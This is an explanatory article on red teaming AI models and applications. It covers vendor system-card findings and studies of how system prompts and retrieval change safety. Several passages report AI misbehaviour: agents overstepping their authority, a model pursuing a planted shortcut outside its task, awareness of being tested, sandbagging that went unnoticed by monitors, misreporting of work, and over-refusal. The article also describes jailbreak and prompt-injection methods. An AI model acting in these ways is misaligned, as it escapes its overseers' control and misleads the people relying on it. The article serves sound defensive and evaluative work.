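# Red teaming AI applications and foundation models: who should test what

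## Models, applications and red teaming

In artificial intelligence, red teaming is an organised search for a system's failures in which people or programs try to provoke them. The system may be a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model such as a large language model, or an application, which is a product built on such a model. The two often come from different organisations. A model vendor trains the foundation model and offers it to others. A deployer provides an application to its users, whether it built the application or bought it (the EU AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly). There may also be an integrator, a firm that builds applications on someone else's model and sells them to deployers. All of these organisations can run a red team, but they have access to different targets.

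### One message through an application

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer assistant on its website. A customer writes that a sofa arrived with a torn arm and asks for a refund.

The message first goes through an input filter, often called a guardrail, which is a separate check that can block or alter it. The retailer may have written the filter, bought it from a security firm, or switched on one that the model vendor offers. The application's code then assembles the text that the model will receive. This text begins with the system prompt, written by the retailer or its integrator. The system prompt contains standing instructions that precede every customer's message, such as which subjects to cover, what tone to take, and when to pass a case to a human. In the next step, retrieval (also known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), the application searches the retailer's files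 for passages on returns and pastes them into the input so that the model can answer from them. The retailer controls those files, though outsiders may have written some of them, such as customer reviews.

The vendor's model comes in only at this point, when it takes the whole bundle and generates text. Even the model may not be entirely the vendor's work, because the retailer or integrator may have fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on examples such as old service transcripts.

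The generated text may be a reply or a request to use a tool, a function that lets the model act outside the conversation, in this case by looking up the order or issuing the refund. The retailer's software runs the function with whatever permissions the retailer gave it and returns the result to the model. An application in which the model chooses and carries out a series of such calls is an agent. Finally, an output filter checks the draft reply, and the website displays it.

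Real products are built in much the same way. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the company's search assistant sent the user's prompt, the recent conversation, a "metaprompt" (Microsoft's name for the system prompt) and the top search results to OpenAI's GPT-4. Classifiers checked inputs and outputs for harmful content. When they flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search.

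A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text arrives in something the application reads. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants material in a knowledge base that the model will later consult. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, gives a related example in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), in which someone posts a product review containing a phishing link and the assistant includes the link in its summary. Other failures happen without an attacker. One is over-refusal, in which an application refuses requests it exists to serve. For example, the retailer's filter might take "torn arm" for an injury and refuse to discuss the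 sofa.

### What red teaming is, and what it is not

Red teaming began in the military and spread to computer security, then to AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that it was originally an exercise in critical thinking, but that in generative AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models.

People still use "red teaming" for work of different scope. The definition in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, which collects case studies from large AI developers, applies to "AI systems and products" and covers harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. In *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, the UK communications regulator Ofcom describes a narrower task, attacking a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. Practitioners differ in a similar way. Among the participants in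 *Organization Matters* (2025), two who worked for outside testing firms spoke of simulating adversaries to detect technical risks, while five others stressed finding harmful content before it appears. A company that orders "a red team exercise" without specifying the scope could get either kind of work.

Three neighbouring activities often go under the same name.

A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, which makes models comparable, but no public benchmark will include questions about the furniture retailer's refund policy. Red teamers choose each attempt based on what the last one revealed. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that red teaming, unlike static benchmarks, can simulate real-world usage. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), likewise describes its aim as going beyond model-level safety benchmarks by imitating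 real attacks on complete systems.

Penetration testing targets the software around the model, such as servers, logins and databases. Its successes are usually obvious, and OWASP gives the theft of an administrator's credentials as the typical example. When red teaming a generative model, the tester must first decide whether a bad answer came from the attack or from ordinary variation in the output. The two kinds of testing still overlap, because an AI application runs on ordinary software, and OWASP counts conventional testing of that software as part of red teaming.

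Systematic measurement estimates how often a known failure happens. Microsoft distinguishes it from red teaming in *The new Bing*. Specialists wrote templates for conversations likely to end in harmful content, and a program played the user in those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, following guidelines that staff had revised until its labels agreed closely with those of human reviewers. The labels yielded a failure rate, which should not be inferred from the examples in a red team's log.

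AI systems are probabilistic, so the same input can fail as an attack once and succeed the next time, as Microsoft pointed out in a 2023 post about its AI Red Team. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under stated conditions. If an attack works on 2 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power *n*. Fifteen attempts will miss the fault about 74 percent of the time, and it takes 35 to get better than even odds of seeing it at least once. In a product with thousands of users, the same fault will appear regularly. A short exercise that finds no fault is therefore weak evidence that none exists, though a single successful attack proves that one does.

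### Security, content and the ordinary user

Red teams look for two broad kinds of problems. Security red teaming tests whether someone can steal data or the model itself, or take control of what the application does. Content red teaming tests whether the system will produce harmful material, such as Microsoft's examples of stereotyping and the glorification of violence. The skills differ, so separate expert teams may handle them, as OWASP notes. Still, one fault can belong to both categories, as when the planted review breaches security and causes a content failure in what the customer reads.

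Conventional security testers mostly imitate attackers. For Bing, Microsoft's testers also examined how the product handled ordinary questions from regular users, and the company used non-adversarial "stress-testers" alongside its red team. When outsiders began using Bing in a limited preview, Microsoft learned that very long chats could make the answers repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone, even when nobody was attacking the system. The company responded by capping the number of turns in a session.

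Whether or not the user is hostile, a useful test needs a threat model that states who might cause harm, by what route, with what access, and to what or whom. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds AI red teaming weak on this point. It collects several complaints, including that researchers count successful jailbreaks without asking whether a web search would have turned up the same information. For the retailer, a count of successful attacks would include both a jailbreak that produces a rude poem and one that reveals another customer's address, though only the second would put a customer at risk.

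### Two levels: GPT-4, then Bing Chat

In its 2023 post, Microsoft wrote that AI red teaming generally takes place at two levels, the base model and the application. Much of the later guidance has kept this distinction. Model-level testing examines the model itself, usually through its programming interface, before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. Application-level testing examines the finished product in the configuration people will use. Microsoft's example was its own search assistant, Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot in Bing.

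Red teaming of the base model began in the second half of 2022, months before GPT-4's public release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 specialists in fields such as law, policy, engineering and security probed the model without any of Microsoft's safeguards. They also gave a few national security experts access and interviewed them afterwards. The exercise was deliberately open-ended and aimed to list as many risks and ways of failing as possible. Microsoft uses testing at this level to learn early on how people could misuse a model, what it can and cannot do, and which applications would suit it. The findings can also go back to the developers of the next version.

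As Bing Chat matured, a larger group of more than 50 specialists attacked the product with its safeguards in place. In weekly sprints, they tested the highest-priority features and risks, recorded their findings and passed them to the colleagues responsible for measurement and fixes. Testing the entire search experience can expose failures that the model's safety training does not cover, and it shows whether the product-specific safeguards work.

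The testers of Bing Chat already had the list of risks from the GPT-4 exercise, and they still found enough new ones to change the order of priorities. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that testing the downstream application is necessary because many risks depend on context. The conclusion is sensible, but this case is limited evidence for it. It is a company's account of its own work, it does not name the new risks, and the Bing Chat group was more than twice the size of the GPT-4 group. Some of the new risks might also have turned up in the raw model if as many people had tested it for as long.

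The Bing Chat case also shows that the level being tested, model or application, does not determine who does the testing. Microsoft did not train GPT-4, but it tested the base model in partnership with OpenAI, with early access that an ordinary customer would not have. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts, who tried early versions of the model and also versions with safeguards under development. The rule that the vendor tests the model and the deployer tests the application is therefore a rough guide, and the testing of Bing Chat did not follow it.

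Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, part of its training material, still teaches red teaming at two levels, the model and the application. Later critics have mostly objected that testers neglect the application level. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* holds that testers must treat AI systems as systems, and Majumdar and colleagues propose a "macro" level covering a system's whole life alongside a "micro" level for the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports this criticism with the research finding that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in new and more complex ones.

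### OWASP's four areas

The word "application" covers a lot to test. In January 2025, OWASP divided the work into four areas, which the table applies to the furniture retailer.

| Area | What testers examine | A test of the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Bias, toxicity, resistance to jailbreaks, the model's origins | Does the bare model write abuse on request? |
| Implementation testing | System prompt, filters, retrieved data | Does a planted review change the advice customers get? |
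| Infrastructure assessment | Hosting, connected components, software suppliers | Can text from the model run a command on the order server? |
| Runtime behaviour analysis | People, business processes, other AI components | Do staff approve refunds merely because the assistant proposed them? |

Only the top row describes something the vendor could have tested before the retailer's product existed. The guide is not consistent about the four areas, however. Its body calls the third area "system" rather than infrastructure. Its checklists put attempts to extract the system prompt under model evaluation, although the deployer or integrator usually writes that prompt, and they list tests of rate limits under all three of the other areas. A team can use the four areas to check that it hasn't forgotten anything, but not to decide who is responsible for what.

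OWASP has since issued a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, and the project's page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, advertises an "eight-phase methodology". NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the phases as successive stages of an engagement: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points of attack, exploitation, persistence and escalation, assessing the impact, reporting, and remediation. On that description, the phases do not replace the four areas, which divide the work by the part of the system under test, and a team could go through all eight phases within any one area. The details may change, since NeuralTrust's notice of July 2026 described the manual as a draft open for public comment.

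Microsoft tells customers who build on the OpenAI models it hosts to identify the harms relevant to their own model, application and deployment scenario. If the vendor has already tested the model, the furniture retailer has to work out what is left to test and who should test it.

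## What a model vendor's red teaming covers

A deployer usually learns what its vendor tested by reading the system card, which the vendor publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. These cards are long, so vendors also publish summaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on September 3 with GPT-6 Astra, makes seven points, five of which compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra does better than Sol on jailbreaks, staying within its authorised scope, browsing and office work, and high-risk requests, but it is harder to monitor because its written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing.

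Anthropic also argues by comparison. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying traits. This is a sensible way to decide how much new testing a model needs, though it makes the new verdict depend on the old one. For a deployer, the more basic problem with comparisons is that a model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still fail too often for a particular job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the absolute figures for Astra and the conditions under which OpenAI obtained them.

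### The harms on the vendors' lists

OpenAI's card for Astra gives the most space to three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI rated Astra below "High" for AI research, "High" for biology and chemistry, and "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. The card also covers self-harm, violence, sexual content, the treatment of users under 18, health advice, factual errors, false reports by the model about its own work, and harmful actions by agents.

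Anthropic's list is similar. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 adds user wellbeing, honesty and safety in agentic work.

A vendor can foresee these harms without knowing who its customers are. Some resemble harms that deployers worry about. For example, OpenAI tested whether Astra makes unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces, and the furniture retailer fears improper refunds. But OpenAI wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as authorised. The test can therefore show that Astra is generally careful with money, but not whether it understands the retailer's rule about sofas returned after 30 days.

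### Bare model, safeguarded model, finished product

OpenAI's results for Astra come from tests of quite different targets. The table gives one or two examples of each.

| Test | Configuration | Testers | Extent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Model alone, production safeguards off | OpenAI, with attacker models | A fixed set of prompts in five categories | Astra refused 91.5 to 98.3 percent, depending on the category |
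| Offensive security skills | Isolated environment without public internet access | Irregular, a security firm | 226 challenges in the largest suite | Astra solved 86; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
| Harmful biology requests | Model with safeguards | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Not given | Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3 percent of harmless ones |
| New jailbreaks | Model with safeguards, through a special testing interface | Four private red-teaming organisations | Not given | No jailbreak met the severity criteria |
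| Misleading notifications | "Dots", OpenAI's always-on agents | OpenAI | 151 tasks | No misaligned behaviour observed |

OpenAI runs its everyday safety tests on the model without its filters, because good filters could hide the model's bad behaviour. For the jailbreak test, it had attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, write prompts designed to break earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3 percent of the prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent. As OpenAI warns, this gap is exaggerated because the prompts were designed to defeat older models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra did well only because it had learned to recognise one attacker's style.

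Tests of the bare model can still understate its dangerous capabilities, because it may refuse questions it could answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, for which the expert benchmark was 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI took the cautious reading, which put Astra above the expert benchmark. For some tests, OpenAI avoids this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse and is never given to customers.

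Testing the model with its safeguards measures how hard it would be for someone to get dangerous help from the service. In production, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model examines the response and can block it. OpenAI's internal red team attacked these safeguards. Unlike outsiders, the team could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and the internal policies behind the safeguards. One measured part of their automated search took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The team found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

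The four outside organisations could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary customer could. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which concern how much prohibited content a jailbreak unlocks and how much less capable it makes the model. A trick that makes the retailer's assistant insult a customer would barely count under those criteria.

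SecureBio's figures show that stronger safeguards can also block more harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3 percent of harmless requests, compared with 99 percent. A company that sells laboratory supplies might notice the extra refusals in biology, though few furniture shops will.

Vendors also do full application-level testing, but of their own products. OpenAI's dots, launched on September 29, are agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser and can work across email, Slack and text messages. Human testers posed as coworkers or marketplace websites and tried to extract data from the dots. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the instructions for when dots must ask and retested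 selected scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities, on the grounds that they were difficult to exploit.

Another test of dots found a problem that only long-running work would expose. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed, often without notice. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten. None of the runs had severe consequences.

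Customers who build on a model do not automatically get the fixes a vendor makes to its own product. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and that there was room for improvement on child safety. The company largely addressed both by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, and left the training fix for later models. A deployer that uses the same model through the API writes its own system prompt and so starts without that fix. Other vendor tests leave out the vendor's own product instructions, and their results may suit such a deployer better. For example, OpenAI includes standard instructions against misreporting work in all its own products, but it measured how often Astra misreports its work without them, which is closer to the conditions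 of someone else's application.

Safeguards also vary by interface. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that it is acting outside the user's instructions, but not in the Chat Completions interface for developers, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. The retailer would need to know which interface its integrator uses before relying on this monitoring.

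### How a vendor runs an outside campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public description of how a vendor recruits and manages outside testers. OpenAI has run external red teaming campaigns since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Each campaign has four steps: choosing the testers, choosing the version of the model, giving the testers an interface and instructions, and turning their findings into evaluations.

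OpenAI starts with a threat model when choosing testers. Its staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and bias mattered more, so OpenAI gave more weight to testers' experience with those. It also considers testers' age, gender, education, location and language. Testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms.

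Each version a vendor could test has a drawback. Testing an early model without safeguards reveals its raw capabilities, but the model is awkward to use and the findings may be obsolete by release. A late version with most safeguards in place is more representative, though it may still lack parts of the production system such as account enforcement. According to Ahmad and colleagues, only the released system fully matches what users get, but testing it finds faults only after the public has access.

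The interface influences what testers find. API access suits large numbers of automated attempts, while testers using the consumer product tend to behave more like ordinary users. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side. Instructions for discovering unknown risks leave testers free to explore, while those for more structured campaigns specify the subject, threat model and report format. For each finding, testers commonly record the prompt, the output, the type of harm, and a severity rating with their reasons for it.

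After the campaign, OpenAI's staff check each example against company policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. If testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company decides. OpenAI then uses the useful prompts to build automated tests, which it can run on later versions. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 generated variations on the red teamers' prompts, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the ones that broke the rules.

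Outsiders can notice problems that nobody planned to test for. Red teamers found that the speech model GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. Campaigns take a lot of time and money, and smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale. Testers must read disturbing material, and early access can give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

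By the time of Astra, automated attackers and specialist organisations were doing much of the testing that OpenAI described. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested whether overseers could follow Astra's reasoning. It ran four evaluations in a limited time and could not complete those in which the model acts as an agent. It concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether Astra would do so in practice.

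### What a result proves

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but a series of unsuccessful attacks only limits how common the failure is likely to be, and that limit can be loose. If a system fails on a proportion *p* of tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest reasonably plausible failure rate, which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. OpenAI saw no failures in 151 tasks with misleading notifications, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent. In another test, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16 percent.

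Even these limits apply only to tasks like those tested. In one experiment, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut, outside the assigned task, in very difficult security exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued it in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the experiment involved only two planted services and one unusual kind of task.

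A test that records no successful attacks can understate what a model is able to do. The firm Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. But when OpenAI's own specialists gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and many hours, it broke into hardened software, including a widely used browser. The two findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed.

Test results are also harder to interpret when the model can tell that it is being tested. In a simulation based on real coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such awareness in 8.83 percent of runs, compared with 0.75 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI checked whether this awareness could explain the good results of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. When it excluded every task where any of the models compared had shown such signs, the drop in serious misbehaviour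 relative to GPT-5.6 Sol was about the same, at 37 percent instead of 36. This suggests that awareness expressed in the models' reasoning does not explain the improvement, but it cannot rule out an effect from unexpressed awareness. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

The other main limit on a result is that it applies only to the configuration tested. OpenAI offers vetted security professionals a form of access called Daybreak Blue, in which Astra refuses fewer requests. On tasks that involve showing that a software flaw can be exploited, the same model completed 2.4 percent under standard access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. A buyer who relied on the figure for one form of access while using the other would be badly misinformed.

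Configuration can also distort comparisons between vendors. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes from a footnote in OpenAI's launch material that Anthropic's scores on some cybersecurity tests come from Mythos rather than the publicly available Fable 5.1. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos runs with fewer safety classifiers. Anthropic covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one system card, so readers have to check which one each score belongs to.

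A jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail against the production filters, and OpenAI says its bare-model tests measure only one layer of its defences. Before citing a vendor's result as evidence for or against an application, a deployer needs to find out which version, safeguards, interface and tools were involved. The deployer also needs to check the result's date, because published results can be corrected. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding that it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

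### The case for relying on the vendor

Despite these limits, much of this work is beyond the ability of any deployer. To measure how much a model could help a weapons maker, testers need versions that do not refuse, specialists who can judge the answers, and preferably laboratory data that the model has never seen. OpenAI used unpublished experimental results from outside scientists for several of its biology tests. SecureBio could test a helpful-only version of Astra only because OpenAI supplied one. Having thousands of companies repeat such experiments would also be undesirable, since Ahmad and colleagues warn that the findings can help people misuse a model.

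Vendors can also act on their findings in ways that others cannot. A deployer that discovers a jailbreak can add a filter or rewrite the model's instructions, but the vendor can train the next version to resist the whole family of attacks, as OpenAI did with attacks generated by GPT-Red, and every customer benefits. A search that takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours makes sense for a vendor, which can spread the expense across all the products built on its model, but not for one furniture retailer.

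The weakness in this case is that the vendor mostly evaluates its own work. OpenAI chose the tests and the outside organisations, its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and it has not published the detailed internal report behind that decision. OpenAI has reason to withhold the parts that would help attackers, but customers are left to trust a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Ahmad and colleagues, writing from inside OpenAI, themselves call for outsiders to set thresholds and for accountability when testers discover a risk. The vendor's evidence is most persuasive on dangerous capabilities, where the vendor has the best access and outside bodies have checked some of the results, but it offers almost nothing on the retailer's refunds.

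## How prompts, retrieved documents and fine-tuning change a tested model

A furniture retailer cannot expect a model vendor to have tested its refund rule, but the vendor's tests may seem to settle the more general dangers. If skilled testers could not get abuse or weapons advice out of the model, an assistant built on the same model should not produce them either. Three premises explain why this does not follow:

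1. A red-team result holds for the configuration and the attacks that the testers used.
2. A deployer changes parts of the configuration that affect the system's behaviour.
3. Such changes can create failures that the tested configuration did not have.

Therefore, the vendor's result does not establish that the application is safe.

The vendor's result alone cannot show that the application is safe. The application may well be safe, and a good filter can make it safer than the bare model.

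Even small changes support the first premise. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), which covers models in the GPT-4 series, warns that a model can look robust to one wording of a request but prove fragile when testers reword it slightly. Larger differences between systems determine which attacks are possible. Purpura and colleagues list the type of system, its infrastructure, its conversation history and its access privileges as such differences. For instance, an assistant that remembers the conversation is open to attacks that build up over several messages, which a test of single prompts will miss.

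The second premise describes what deployers do. The retailer writes a system prompt, connects its files and perhaps fine-tunes the model (it may also add tools, which can fail in other ways). The third premise is empirical, and researchers have tested it for each of these changes.

### The arithmetic of untested inputs

An application's failure rate is a sum over all the inputs it receives:

failure rate = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

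Deployment changes both *p*(*x*), the share of all inputs that are *x*, and *f*(*x*), how often the system fails on *x*.

The first factor alone can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of messages from people in distress and on 0.01 percent of all others. If messages from people in distress make up 0.1 percent of the vendor's test sample, the overall failure rate is about 0.015 percent. If they make up 10 percent of the traffic at a debt advice service, the rate is about 0.51 percent, or 34 times as high, although the model has not changed. When the deployer also rewrites the system prompt, adds documents or fine-tunes the model, *f*(*x*) changes too, because the same message may now get a different answer.

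Now suppose that a vendor draws 3,000 inputs at random and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the same 3/*n* limit that applied to OpenAI's 151 tasks, the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A deployer then launches an application in which 20 percent of the inputs are of a kind the vendor never sampled. Even if the model behaves identically on the other 80 percent, the trials provide no information about the new kind, on which it could in principle fail every time. The bound for the whole application is therefore

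0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 20.1%

A fifth is the lowest upper limit on the failure rate that the vendor's trials can support without further assumptions. It is not a forecast, and few products fail on that many of their inputs. Testing the new inputs is the way to lower the limit.

Even the 0.1 percent figure is generous to the vendor, because the rule of three assumes random sampling. Red teamers pick inputs they think will work and then vary the promising ones, so 3,000 attempts may amount to a few dozen ideas. These inputs are harder than what most customers would type, so when capable testers find no failures, that is better evidence than the same number of ordinary messages would provide, at least about the kinds of attack they tried. But it doesn't show how often the system will fail in use, and an attack nobody thought of could still work every time.

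### Changing the system prompt

A model that refuses more harmful requests after a deployer rewrites its system prompt may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separated these two effects with signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how well someone tells signal from noise.

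The researchers wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They expressed each priority at three levels of clarity, with three wordings for each level. They then gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt. For ten open-weight models, this part of the study used 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones. Another language model classified each answer without seeing the request or the system prompt.

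Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* (for "false alarm") the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The method then gives two numbers:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A higher *d′* means that the model separates unsafe from safe requests better. A lower *c* means that it is readier to refuse anything.

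The choice of model had by far the largest effect on *d′*. The priority in the system prompt had only a small effect, which varied from model to model, and clearer prompts had no significant effect. But system prompts did change *c*, which averaged 0.553 when the prompt told the model to answer directly and 0.302 when it told the model to refuse unsafe requests. *c* shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. Spelling out the rules and adding a default for uncertain cases also made models refuse more.

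Under the method's assumptions, a model with a *d′* of 2.4, near the study's average, would refuse about 82 percent of unsafe requests and 7 percent of safe ones with the average "refuse" prompt. With the average "answer" prompt, it would refuse about 74 percent of unsafe requests and 4 percent of safe ones. A deployer that tells its assistant to be direct and helpful can therefore raise the share of unsafe requests the model does not refuse from 18 to 26 percent, though some of those responses will be clarifying questions or safe alternatives.

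The prompts also did not reliably produce the intended behaviour. Instructions to ask for clarification raised the share of answers that did so from 32.3 to 47.4 percent. Instructions to treat quoted or retrieved text as untrusted raised the share of answers that visibly did so from 0.23 to only 0.96 percent. This last result is hard to interpret because the classifier counted the behaviour only when the answer mentioned it, and a model can ignore a planted instruction without comment. The labels are also fallible in general. A human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 answers from the most advanced models.

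A system prompt can matter more when it introduces a rule that the model would not otherwise apply. *MinorBench* (2025) measures whether models refuse requests that are unsuitable for children. Without child-safety instructions, most of the six models tested refused fewer than 10 percent of these requests. Explicit instructions greatly raised the rates for nearly all of them, though reasoning models such as o3-mini lagged behind. The models had no reason to assume that the user was a child, so the low initial rates are not necessarily a fault. But the results show that a school could learn little from a vendor's general refusal rate, and that a deployer's own prompt can also remove failures.

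These studies tested short prompts with one main purpose. A real system prompt may be several pages long and include instructions on refunds, tone and safety, and the model processes it together with earlier messages and retrieved text. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings hold in such settings.

### Adding retrieved documents

Retrieval should make an assistant safer if the documents are trustworthy, because the model can rely on them instead of its memory. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this with 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that a standard search method ranked most relevant. In the main retrieval condition, the researchers told the model to use only those paragraphs. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, labelled each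 answer safe or unsafe.

Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. The rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and its unsafe answers spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all of them. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

To check whether dangerous information in Wikipedia itself could explain the unsafe answers, An and colleagues had two models screen the retrieved paragraphs. They found harmful answers in only 5.3 percent of the sets. The table shows how often six of the models answered unsafely, depending on what the search returned.

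| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were rare, so Llama-3-8B gave about 82 percent of its unsafe answers when the retrieved documents were safe. Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, one model derived advice on evading pursuit from a passage on how police track vehicles by GPS. In other cases, a model was told to use only the documents but added dangerous details from its own training. An and colleagues suspect that models stop refusing such questions because summarising sources differs so much from the situations in their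 safety training.

Gemma-7B's unusually low rate is misleading because the model was bad at finding information, including the dangerous kind. When the researchers gave it harmless questions and documents that contained the answers, it still refused 22.2 percent of the time, while no other model refused more than 5 percent. A deployer that improved the model's retrieval might lose this accidental protection.

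In this experiment, the models received different instructions with and without documents, so the documents may not account for the whole change. The researchers also relied on automated screening to decide which documents were safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate harmful questions answerable from Wikipedia, and put 346 of them to five open-weight models under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

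All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the answer was in the documents. When the documents were only on topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe responses at roughly the same rate as without documents or less often, Phi-4 was slightly worse, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly worse. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent, but when given related documents, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then supplied the steps from memory. Random documents produced the fewest unsafe responses in every model, so extra text alone does not cause the problem.

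This weakens the finding that safe documents make most models less safe, but supports a version of it for some models. Qwen's results matter more to a deployer. It was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe both when the documents contained the answer and when they were only on topic. A deployer who chose it for its results without retrieval would have misjudged its safety with retrieval.

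Many of the refusals with random documents also occurred because the documents did not cover the question, and the model often did not mention that the request was dangerous. A furniture retailer's files would usually not cover a question about explosives, but a chemicals distributor's files might contain the answer. The same model could look equally safe in both companies' early tests and behave differently once the distributor had loaded its technical library.

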